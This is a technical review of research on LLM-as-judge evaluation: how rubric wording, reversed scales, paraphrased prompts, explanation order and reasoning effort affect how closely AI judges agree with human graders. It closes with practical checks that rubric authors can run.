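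### How judges converge on a reading that people don't share

According to Han and Kim, they got this result because the editor saw what the judges thought but had no information about what the experts had meant. Suppose, for example, that a rubric for household-repair answers says an answer "should be complete". Three judges take this to mean that it lists every step, and two take it to mean that it gives the person asking enough to finish the job. The experts who graded the answers meant the second.

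Four of the ten possible pairs of judges interpret the clause the same way. The editor then changes it to "lists every step", and all ten pairs agree on its meaning. Inter-judge agreement rises, but the number of judges using the experts' standard falls from two to none. The other wording would have raised inter-judge agreement just as much with all five judges matching the experts, so the alpha between judges can't be used to distinguish the two outcomes.

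Judges can also make the same obvious mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if an answer does not ask the user for more information. While checking their setup, Han and Kim gave the judges an invented answer that only asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked the criterion as met. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the answer should fail, but then gave the opposite verdict.

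Shared readings also appear in ordinary grading, without any edits. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation for each type of grader pair.

| Quality graded | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
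| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

If judges and people had been grading the same quality with independent errors, the square-root rule used for M-GATE would put the last column at about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.50. The actual values are all lower, and the first two are much lower. Task quality comes closest, and it was the only one of the three that graders could check against definite requirements. This fits the idea that judges and people disagree most on matters of taste, but one checkable rubric isn't enough to establish a rule.

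AI judges can agree with each other more than with people even when they all use the same written criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch found this on all seven sets of material they tested, each with graded levels. One of the judges was Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They expected such a different kind of model to make different mistakes. But on a sample of Jev's most confident errors, ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent.

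ELLIPSE, where Kucia and colleagues found their judges too harsh, was again the worst case. Human raters gave 36.3% of their grades at the top two levels, but none of the five judges in the main comparison gave more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Their judges read the researchers' own version of each rubric, whereas the raters had worked from the original instructions. The top level for grammar was also labelled "native-like", which a judge could easily take literally.

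Not every model read the level descriptions so harshly. Given the same descriptions, a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human grade on 51.0% of ELLIPSE items, almost the same as the 51.4% agreement between individual raters and their colleagues. Decider may have learned something about how people grade, since its training data included human ratings from another of the seven sets, but the researchers have no firm explanation.

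People may also reward things that the rubric doesn't mention. On ASAP 2.0, essay length correlated at 0.71 with human scores and at 0.47 with Llama 3.1 70B's scores. Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept closer to the rubric than people did, which would explain some of its disagreement with them. The inference is shaky, because longer essays may simply be better developed.

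### Telling a clearer rubric from a better one

A rubric is clearer if its readers agree more about what it means, but it is better only if it produces the grades its user wants. Han and Kim's rewrites for SummEval were clearer to five language models, but it is not known whether they were clearer to anyone else. Testing this would require two groups of people who have never graded the material, one using the old text and one using the new. If the group using the new text agrees more, the edit removed a real ambiguity; otherwise, the new wording may just fit habits that the models share.

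The obvious way to test whether a rubric is better is to compare the judge's grades with human grades on fresh answers, but the comparison has to be fair. Averaging several raters removes some of their individual noise, so a judge that is compared with the average has an easier target than a rater who is compared with one colleague. On task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the judges' correlation with people rose from 0.418 to 0.519 when they used the average human grade, which would put the judges above the human figure of 0.474. To make the comparison fair, they hold out one rater and compare both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. Measured this way, the typical judge had a correlation of about 0.49 on task quality and the held-out person about 0.55. On linguistic acceptability, the figures were about 0.25 and 0.43.

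In the same test, the average of two judges was already closer to the other raters on task quality than the held-out person was. On the other two qualities, even all five judges together did not get as close as that person did. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar judges would not close the gap, because the judges make many of the same errors.

In both Han and Kim's experiment and Huynh and colleagues', the existing human grades have a further limitation because people gave them using the original rubric. If an edited rubric states the purpose of the grading better, a judge that follows it could agree less with those grades and still be an improvement. To find out, people would have to grade some of the answers again with the new rubric. A full design would therefore include grades from both people and judges with both the old and the new rubric, but none of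 these studies has all four sets.

When judges agree with each other but not with people, a few tests can help find the cause. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the judges the raters' original instructions, or an example essay for each level. If either closes the gap, the rubric was missing something the raters knew. They also suggest giving the judges' instructions to untrained people. If those people grade as harshly as the models, the instructions are the cause. If they grade like the original raters, the models are applying a different standard when given the same instructions.

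Han and Kim advise using disagreement between judges to find the ambiguous clauses, then settling each one with a few human grades or the original instructions. For the repair service, that could simply involve asking the experts whether "complete" means every step or just enough to get the job done.

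## Whether judges apply the criteria as written

A judge can match human grades without following its rubric, for example if the judge and the people both favour accurate, well-organised answers. Editing the rubric while keeping the answers fixed tests more directly whether the judge applies the criteria. Its verdicts should change on the affected answers when an edit changes what a criterion means, but stay the same when an edit changes only the wording. A judge has to pass both tests, because one that ignored the rubric completely would still pass the second.

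### Reversing the meaning of a criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues took criteria from 1,000 HealthBench conversations and had a judge grade the same answer against the original criterion and against a version with the opposite meaning.

| | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
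| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. The only judge in the study was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2024, so the figures don't measure how stronger judges behave.

They also exaggerate, perhaps greatly, how often even this judge failed, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. The HealthBench criterion about antibiotics rewards saying that they don't treat viral infections. If the reversed version rewards saying that they do, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither, and "not met" is right both times. Criteria with several parts have the same problem when the answer has to meet every part, as in the judge prompt from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). An answer that gives the dose but not the timing fails both "gives the dose and the timing" and "gives neither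 the dose nor the timing".

Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, but an answer may still meet neither version of a criterion. The only clear contradictions are the cases where the judge marked both versions as met, and those are rare. The true failure rate could therefore lie almost anywhere between the figures in the bottom row of the table and the 83.2% and 67.8% that the paper reports. Some of the changed verdicts may also be due to chance, since the judge ran at temperature 1 and the test had no repeat runs for comparison.

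A companion test is better evidence that this judge is weak. Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote two answers for each of 493 conversations, one to meet the criterion and one to break it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The paper's counts imply that the judge passed 59% of the answers written to pass and 40% of those written to fail. Some answers may not have met or broken the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected the pairs.

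Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some requirements are harder to meet than others, so a classifier could do better than guessing even if the judge read every answer carefully. For example, it could learn that few answers give an exact dose.

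### Making the rules stricter or more lenient

Newer judges do respond when the rules change. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then call the actions safe or unsafe. In one experiment, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. In another, they reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold. The researchers reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording, and subtracted that rate from the effect of rewriting.

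| Judge | Changed under the lenient policy | Changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 6.3% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 1.1% | 7.6 points |

The lenient policy changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, all but one from unsafe to safe. A judge that ignored the policy could not produce that pattern. This pattern doesn't prove that the judges changed the right verdicts, and a loosened rule is easier to follow than a reversed one, but it makes the Qwen result a poor guide to current models.

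In Weng and colleagues' table, real changes altered at least four times as many verdicts as cosmetic ones for every judge, which doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to both with "comparable strength". The cosmetic effect still matters because it should be zero. For DeepSeek and Claude, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front, which changed an extra 9.1% and 6.4% of their verdicts, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, showed no extra changes. The paper still rates it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear cases under equivalent rewrites, but that figure probably reflects ordinary inconsistency, since identical reruns changed its verdicts just as often.

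### Renumbering the levels

A rubric's numbers are only labels for its level descriptions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges treat them that way. In this November 2026 study, seven judges graded answers from five benchmarks on a normal scale and on a reversed one, where 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. The researchers converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale). They also ran the normal prompt twice, which gives a baseline for noise:

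$$\text{deficit} = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

Here $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of scores that match when the normal prompt runs twice, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that match between the normal scale and the converted reversed scale. On SummEval, $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is 81% for Gemma 4 31B and 82% for GPT-5.4. But $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is 98% for Gemma and only 86% for GPT-5.4, so reversal lowered agreement by 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

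The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 pairings of judge and benchmark, and in 30 of them it exceeded the 0.02 that the researchers allowed for noise. GPT-4o mini had the largest deficit on SummEval, at 0.249, but 65% of its scores still matched the originals after conversion back to the original scale. If it had ignored the new numbering, a summary that first scored 5 would have scored 5 again, which converts to 1, and only its 3s would have matched. The numbers seem to influence these judges' scores without overriding the descriptions. People might also make mistakes on a scale where 1 is best, but the study has no human comparison.

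For six of the seven judges, the effect on SummEval was smallest for consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and larger for coherence and relevance. Kim, Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller when a judge can check a criterion against something outside its own impression. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because safety was among the most affected capabilities on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

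Their remedy is to grade once with the normal scale and once with the reversed one, convert the scores to the same direction, and average them. Compared with one normal pass, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests and accuracy in 17 of 21. But averaging any two passes might have helped, since it reduces noise and breaks ties. The researchers checked this with four open judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both two normal passes and two reversed ones in any of the 20 settings. Reversing the scale is therefore more useful for testing judges than for correcting their scores.

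### Rewording the question

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how ordinary paraphrases affected 25 judges. Each of their 880 items came with two versions of the instruction. In one pair, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate", and both required a yes-or-no answer. The judges saw each version twice, so the researchers could measure how often a judge agreed with itself on identical prompts and subtract that from how often it agreed across the two wordings.

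The average loss was 0.181 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 0.057 for judging whether a statement was factually accurate, 0.045 for choosing the better of two responses, and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. When the researchers stopped treating models from the same company as independent evidence, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above their threshold of 0.02. Most of the coherence ratings that changed did so by one point, and merging the five levels into two reduced the loss to 0.074.

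The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very inconsistent, as four results on coherence show.

| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | −0.332 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | −0.206 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | −0.054 |

DeepSeek has the smallest difference but also the least stable scores. It gave different scores on a third of identical prompts, so rewording could not lower its agreement much further. A judge that picks "yes" or "no" at random would agree with itself half the time whether or not the wording changed, so its difference would be zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from results where agreement on identical prompts is below 0.90.

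A fault in an earlier version of their benchmark also made judges look worse than they were. Under one instruction, judges had to say whether a response contained errors, while under the others they had to say whether it was accurate. A judge that answered both correctly had to give opposite yes-or-no answers, which the benchmark recorded as a disagreement. These false disagreements appeared at nearly the same rate for every judge, which helped the researchers trace the fault to the template.

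Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects. They gave five judges five wordings of each prompt, across 12 datasets, at a temperature close to 0. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of grades. Repeating one wording five times gave 0.89, and human annotators working from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The judges averaged 0.40 across the five wordings according to the paper's main table, or 0.24 according to its text. Both figures are far below 0.80, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

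Some of the gap between the two studies comes from the measures, because kappa can be low even when most verdicts match. The rewordings in Prompt Lottery may also have differed more in meaning. For example, one paraphrase changed the criterion for a reply from "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher bar. Annotators gave the pairs an average score of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task. The human baseline partly answers this objection, since people coped with the same differences.

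Wording sometimes changed which model ranked first. When the judge graded the correctness of answers to reading questions, GPT-4o ranged from first to third among four models, and a Qwen model ranged from first to last. On one set of everyday dialogues, all five wordings produced the same ranking. No wording matched human judgments reliably better than the others.

Subasic and colleagues recommend running all five wordings and keeping a score only when more than half of them agree on it. On three datasets, the kept scores correlated with human scores at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for a plain average of the five. But this rule drops the disputed answers, which are probably the hard ones. When the researchers included those answers and scored them with the average, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, so the rule helped on only one dataset. They also didn't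 compare five wordings with five runs of the same wording. RULERS instead fixes its checklist before any grading starts.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested rubrics for customer-support conversations in Korean and English. Agreement fell when a requirement was phrased as a negative, and fell much further in Korean. In one case the judge correctly described what happened in the conversation but then applied the rule backwards, the same kind of error that Claude Haiku 4.5 made on Han and Kim's invented health answer. Adding paired examples did not reduce the gap between the languages. The study recommends phrasing requirements positively where possible.

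### Reading the rubric too literally

A judge can disagree with human raters without ignoring the rubric, because it may have read the rubric more literally than they did. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that unwritten conventions also explain results beyond ELLIPSE. On six of their seven sets of material with graded levels, the decision model Jev and all three ordinary language models gave lower levels on average than the raters did.

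The clearest example is still ELLIPSE, whose grammar levels differ mainly in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal" and don't specify whether to compare the writer with learners or native speakers. Jev and the language models were least accurate on grammar and most accurate on cohesion, whose levels describe features that a reader can point to in the essay.

Other examples suggest different conventions:

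- Raters gave the top level for factual accuracy to 50 of 120 long answers, while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 it scored. One answer that two of three raters put at the top claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. The judges marked it down because the top level's description ruled out such errors. The raters may have been following a looser convention, or they may simply have missed the mistake.
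- In some chatbot conversations, the reply was supposed to use a supplied fact, but the data contained only the placeholder "_nofact". Raters still marked the replies as using the knowledge they had. The language models usually failed them, because there was no fact to use.
- Two sets of chatbot replies used exactly the same text to define "engaging", on a three-level scale. Decider and the language models scored replies 0.73 to 1.10 levels below people on one set and at most 0.33 below on the other. The same words seem to have meant different things to the two groups of raters.

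Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory. They worked out the conventions from the judges' errors and did not test whether writing them down would help. The judges could also share habits from training or tend to avoid giving top marks, and some of the human labels are close calls. Decider's close match with people on ELLIPSE also counts against the account, because Decider was given the same text as the other judges.

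If the judge isn't applying a criterion, the rubric writer should reword it or change the model. If the judge is applying the criterion too literally, repeating it more forcefully could make matters worse, and the writer should instead add the missing convention to the rubric. For ELLIPSE, that might mean adding "compared with other learners of English at this stage".

### Checks to run before relying on a rubric

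An author can adapt these experiments to a sample of a few dozen answers, including some that clearly meet each criterion and some that don't:

1. Grade the sample twice with the same prompt. The share of verdicts that change is the baseline for every other check. If it is above about 10%, fix that first, because it can hide the effect of rewording.
2. Reverse the important criteria, one at a time, so that every answer must meet exactly one of the two versions.
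3. Reword each criterion and move any exceptions. Before running the new version, ask two people whether it is exactly as strict as the old one.
4. If the rubric has numbered levels, reverse the numbers and convert the scores back.
5. Ask the people whose grades matter what the levels assume about the writer, the reader and small mistakes, and write down anything the rubric leaves out.

The checks need to use the same judge, rubric and software as the finished system. Of the small judges in Weng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewrites of one policy and the most affected by rewrites of another. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684 when they ran it through an agent program that graded items in batches.

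Here is a reversal check for one criterion from the household-repair service:

> Original: The answer tells the reader to turn off the water before loosening any fitting.
>
> Reversed: The answer leaves out the instruction to turn off the water before loosening any fitting.

Every answer meets exactly one of these. "The answer tells the reader to leave the water on" would be a bad reversal, because most answers that fail the original would fail it too. The prompt also needs to say that when a criterion describes a fault, "met" means the answer has the fault. This is the usual rule, and *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, states it explicitly for its judge.

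Suppose the author finds 20 answers that give the instruction and 20 that don't, and the judge returns these invented results:

| Original | Reversed | Answers with the instruction | Answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 18 | 0 |
| Not met | Met | 0 | 14 |
| Not met | Not met | 2 | 5 |
| Met | Met | 0 | 1 |

The verdict changed on 32 of the 40 answers (80%). Each of the other eight answers must have one wrong verdict, so at least 8 of the 80 verdicts are wrong. An author could calculate this minimum without knowing which answers gave the instruction. If repeating the original prompt changes only one verdict, ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain all eight errors.

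Checked against which answers actually gave the instruction, the judge was wrong on three of the 40 answers with the original criterion and five with the reversed one. The author can keep the original criterion after reading the three failures, but should be wary of using this judge for penalties that depend on noticing an omission.

With the bad reversal, even a perfect judge would have changed its verdict on only the 20 answers that gave the instruction, assuming none of the others said to leave the water on. If only 7 of the 40 answers had given it, a perfect judge would have changed 17.5% of its verdicts, close to the rate for Gemma's answers in the HealthBench test.

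## Whether explaining first improves the verdict

A judge that misreads a criterion might catch its mistake if it had to write out its reasons before giving a verdict. Researchers have tested this idea since 2023 and reached conflicting results, partly because they compared different things. There are four conditions to keep apart:

| Condition | What the judge writes | What can affect the score |
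|---|---|---|
| Score only | A score | The prompt |
| Score-first | A score, then reasons | The prompt, including its request for reasons |
| Explain-first | Reasons, then a score | The prompt and the reasons |
| Reasoning mode | A long working-out, then any of the outputs above | The prompt, the working-out and any reasons before the score |

Many studies compare a judge that explains before scoring with one that only scores. If the first judge does better, the improvement may come from the reasons it wrote or just from being asked for reasons. Few studies compare it with a judge that scores first and explains afterward. That judge gets the same request but can't use its written reasons when scoring, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order.

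### The first tests, with ChatGPT and GPT-4

Chiang and Lee tested all three visible formats in 2023. They had ChatGPT rate the summaries in SummEval and the chatbot replies in Topical-Chat, and averaged 20 scores for each text. They also tried a prompt that replaced "score only" with an ordinary question, such as how coherent the text was, and left the reply format open. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings.

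| Quality | Score only | Open format | Score-first | Explain-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
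| Replies: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Replies: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Explaining first beat scoring first on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee concluded that neither order was reliably better. Their rank correlations on the summaries support that conclusion, with Kendall's tau averaging 0.358 for score-first and 0.356 for explain-first. For the chatbot replies, the paper reports identical taus for both orders, which looks like a copying error.

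Score-first's large advantage over score only is more surprising, since ChatGPT wrote its reasons too late to use them. Chiang and Lee's guess about defensible scores is one explanation, and the open-format results suggest another. ChatGPT mostly answered both the open-format and "score only" prompts with a bare number, but its correlations were higher with the open format on seven of the eight qualities. On the chatbot replies, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.54, as much as with score-first. Some of the apparent benefit of asking for reasons may therefore come from dropping an awkward instruction in the "score only" prompt.

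A score-first prompt can also save money, because a builder can stop the judge as soon as it has written the score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) did this to grade hundreds of thousands of short texts with OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The judge agreed more closely with human annotations when it scored first than when it explained first, and each judgment needed about 10 tokens instead of 150.

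In another early study, *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) found that the order of score and explanation can change scores substantially. They had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues, all with faults such as repetition or contradictions, on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). In one prompt format, GPT-4's average was 3.26 when it scored first and 5.34 when it explained first, so explaining first made it harsher. A newer version of GPT-4's average barely changed, from 7.69 to 7.54. The researchers collected no human grades, so it is unclear from these figures which order gave better scores.

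Part of the shift probably came from the rest of the prompt, which included a rule to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. A judge that has just listed five problems can easily apply that rule. When Chen and colleagues removed the special rules and regraded one set of dialogues, most scores fell, and scores differed less between formats.

### When the prompt already has criteria

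By 2025, some researchers doubted that explanations were worth generating. Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade BiGGen-Bench answers with and without writing feedback first, then repeated the comparison with parts of the prompt removed. The table shows how GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores, using either a single score at temperature 0 or the average of five sampled scores.

| Prompt | One score, no reasons | One score, explain-first | Average of five, no reasons | Average of five, explain-first |
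|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| No reference answer | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| No criteria | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Explanations made no difference when the judge had the criteria. Without criteria, explaining first raised the correlation by 0.064 for a single score but only 0.021 for an average of five. A judge without criteria has to work out what a good answer needs, and writing an explanation lets it do that before scoring. Averaging seems to provide part of the same benefit with fewer tokens, so Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging direct scores when the prompt has clear criteria.

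Explaining first also kept the judge's scores stable when information was missing. Without criteria, Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores was 0.818 for direct scoring and 0.909 for explain-first. On EvalBiasBench, which contains deliberately misleading answers, the reference answer mattered more. Removing it cut alpha from 0.855 to 0.647 for direct scoring, while alpha for explain-first stayed at about 0.87. The researchers tested only one judge in this comparison and didn't include a score-first prompt.

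### What a short explanation does to the score distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that written explanations often made judges' scores less accurate. When the researchers used the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores, judges were more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons.

The loss depended on the judge and on how the researchers extracted the score. On RewardBench, with answers scored one at a time, explaining first lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 75.2% to 64.6% for Prometheus-2-7B. GPT-4o lost less than a point. When the researchers took the most likely score instead of the mean, GPT-4o gained about a point from explaining, while the three small judges still lost about two points.

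The researchers attribute this to written reasons narrowing the score distribution. Once a judge has written that an answer is thorough, it gives little probability to low scores, even if it was almost as likely to write something less flattering. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. A weighted mean relies on that spread to distinguish answers that would otherwise tie.

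This comparison slightly disadvantages explanations, because it sets the score from one explanation against the whole distribution of direct scores. Averaging the scores from several explanations recovers some of the lost spread, which may be why Yamauchi and colleagues found no loss.

Small judges did need explanations when they had to choose the better of two answers. The table shows their accuracy on MT-Bench, still using probabilities.

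| Judge | Verdict only | Explain-first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 33.4% | 75.4% |

When Prometheus-2 named a winner without explaining its choice, it did worse than guessing. Its developers trained it to write feedback before a verdict, so giving a verdict alone falls outside its training. When it instead scored both answers in one prompt, its accuracy rose to 80.9%, still without an explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that the two scores act as an intermediate step.

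### Removing reasons from pairwise judges

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested more judges on pairwise comparisons. The judges compared every pair of answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question, in both orders. The study counted how often a verdict failed to reverse when the answers swapped places. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

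In the main prompt, the researchers asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict. When they asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent. On the hard questions, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while some models that the researchers class as top-tier, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges depend more on their reasons. That fits the results from Wang, Zhang and Choi's small pairwise judges, but the two models named illustrate it poorly. With explanations, DeepSeek-V3 was less consistent than Qwen3-30B on the hard questions, failing to reverse its verdict on 46.7% of pairs against 41.3%. "Weaker" must therefore refer to the models' general ability, since it doesn't match their consistency as judges.

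The study also measured consistency, not agreement with people. Across its 13 judges, the less consistent ones made more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. That doesn't establish that a prompt that makes a judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

Having the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair reduced inconsistency in its verdicts by 16.1%. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120b helped less. The researchers think judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. A fixed rubric would prevent that, but writing new reasons for each pair wouldn't.

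### HealthBench's official grader

In HealthBench's official grading prompt, the explanation comes before the verdict. Of the six prompts Han and Kim compared, it had the lowest agreement with physicians. Its macro F1 was 0.619, against 0.681 for the score-only prompt built from the original criteria. The paired difference was 0.062 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.088).

It would be easy to take this as evidence against explaining first, but the comparison was exploratory and the prompts differed in several other ways:

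- The official template has its own wording. Han and Kim also changed the output instruction in their own prompt, because some of the official criteria tell the judge to fill in a field called "criteria_met".
- The official format requires an explanation and a true-or-false verdict, whereas the other prompt requires only a numerical score.
- All five judges could write up to 1,024 tokens with the official prompt, but only 64 or 512 with the other.

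The judges may not have explained first. Han and Kim print two of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs in the official format, from their preliminary checks, and both begin with the verdict. In one, the judge passed an invented answer and then explained why it should fail. The paper describes the explanation as coming before the verdict, but in the printed text it comes after. If the judges used the same order in the main experiment, the official prompt was in practice score-first, and its low result is not evidence about whether explaining first helps.

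Other models also don't always follow the requested order. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra for 17 labels on each legal document in a particular order. The model returned valid labels but sorted them alphabetically in all 180 test responses. Alphabetical sorting would also put "criteria_met" before "explanation", though Han and Kim don't say what caused the order in Haiku's output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that telling judges to put the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. A builder who wants reasons first should check the order in the raw output. Naming the fields "analysis" and "verdict" is an easy precaution, because they stay in the right order even if the software sorts them alphabetically.

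### Reasoning modes

A reasoning mode lets the judge reason at much greater length than a brief explanation does. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with the mode on and off. Turning it on raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points at every size. They also compared it with other ways of helping the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

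| Qwen 3 4B | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Mode off, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Mode off, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Mode on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the hard chat questions and the "Reasoning" category, which covers maths and code. With the mode on, the judge used 1.8 times as much computation on average. The mode also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, raising consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%.

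On safety questions, however, a rubric helped more than reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues point out that their safety rubrics define a correct refusal and penalise refusing a harmless request. Thinking harder can help a judge check a calculation, but not work out a policy it hasn't been given. They report that the rubric's advantage held at all model sizes, but in their own table the smallest model scored 44.0% on safety with the rubric, 47.8% without it and 48.1% with reasoning, all worse than guessing. The main results also don't include a judge with both a rubric and the reasoning mode, the combination many builders would want.

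More recent models show a similar benefit. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning reached 84.0% on JudgeBench, matching the much larger GPT-5.6 without reasoning. It took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, while a decision model of the same size took 0.7 seconds. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually helped judges choose between legal answers in Chinese, and that the language they reasoned in made no consistent difference.

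Switching off the reasoning mode may not stop a judge from reasoning, either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no questions and found that models can keep reasoning in their visible output. If a judge does this in an experiment, the "off" condition becomes an explain-first condition, and the measured benefit of the reasoning mode will be too small.

### How much reasoning is enough

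Many current models let the user choose how much they reason. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested these settings on 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their maths answers. Three trained people had graded every conversation against a checklist, and the AI judges graded one criterion per call. The table shows each AI judge's agreement (kappa) with the majority human grade.

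| Reasoning effort | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | – | 0.713 | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| Low | 0.794 | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| Medium | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| High | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 |

Agreement rose with reasoning effort overall, but the pattern varied by judge. GPT-5.4's entire gain came at the first step, where it used an average of only 42 reasoning tokens. Nano and Mini did worse with a little reasoning than with none. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tested judges of agents that operate computers, reports that the same dip sometimes occurred and suggests that a small budget may cut the reasoning short.

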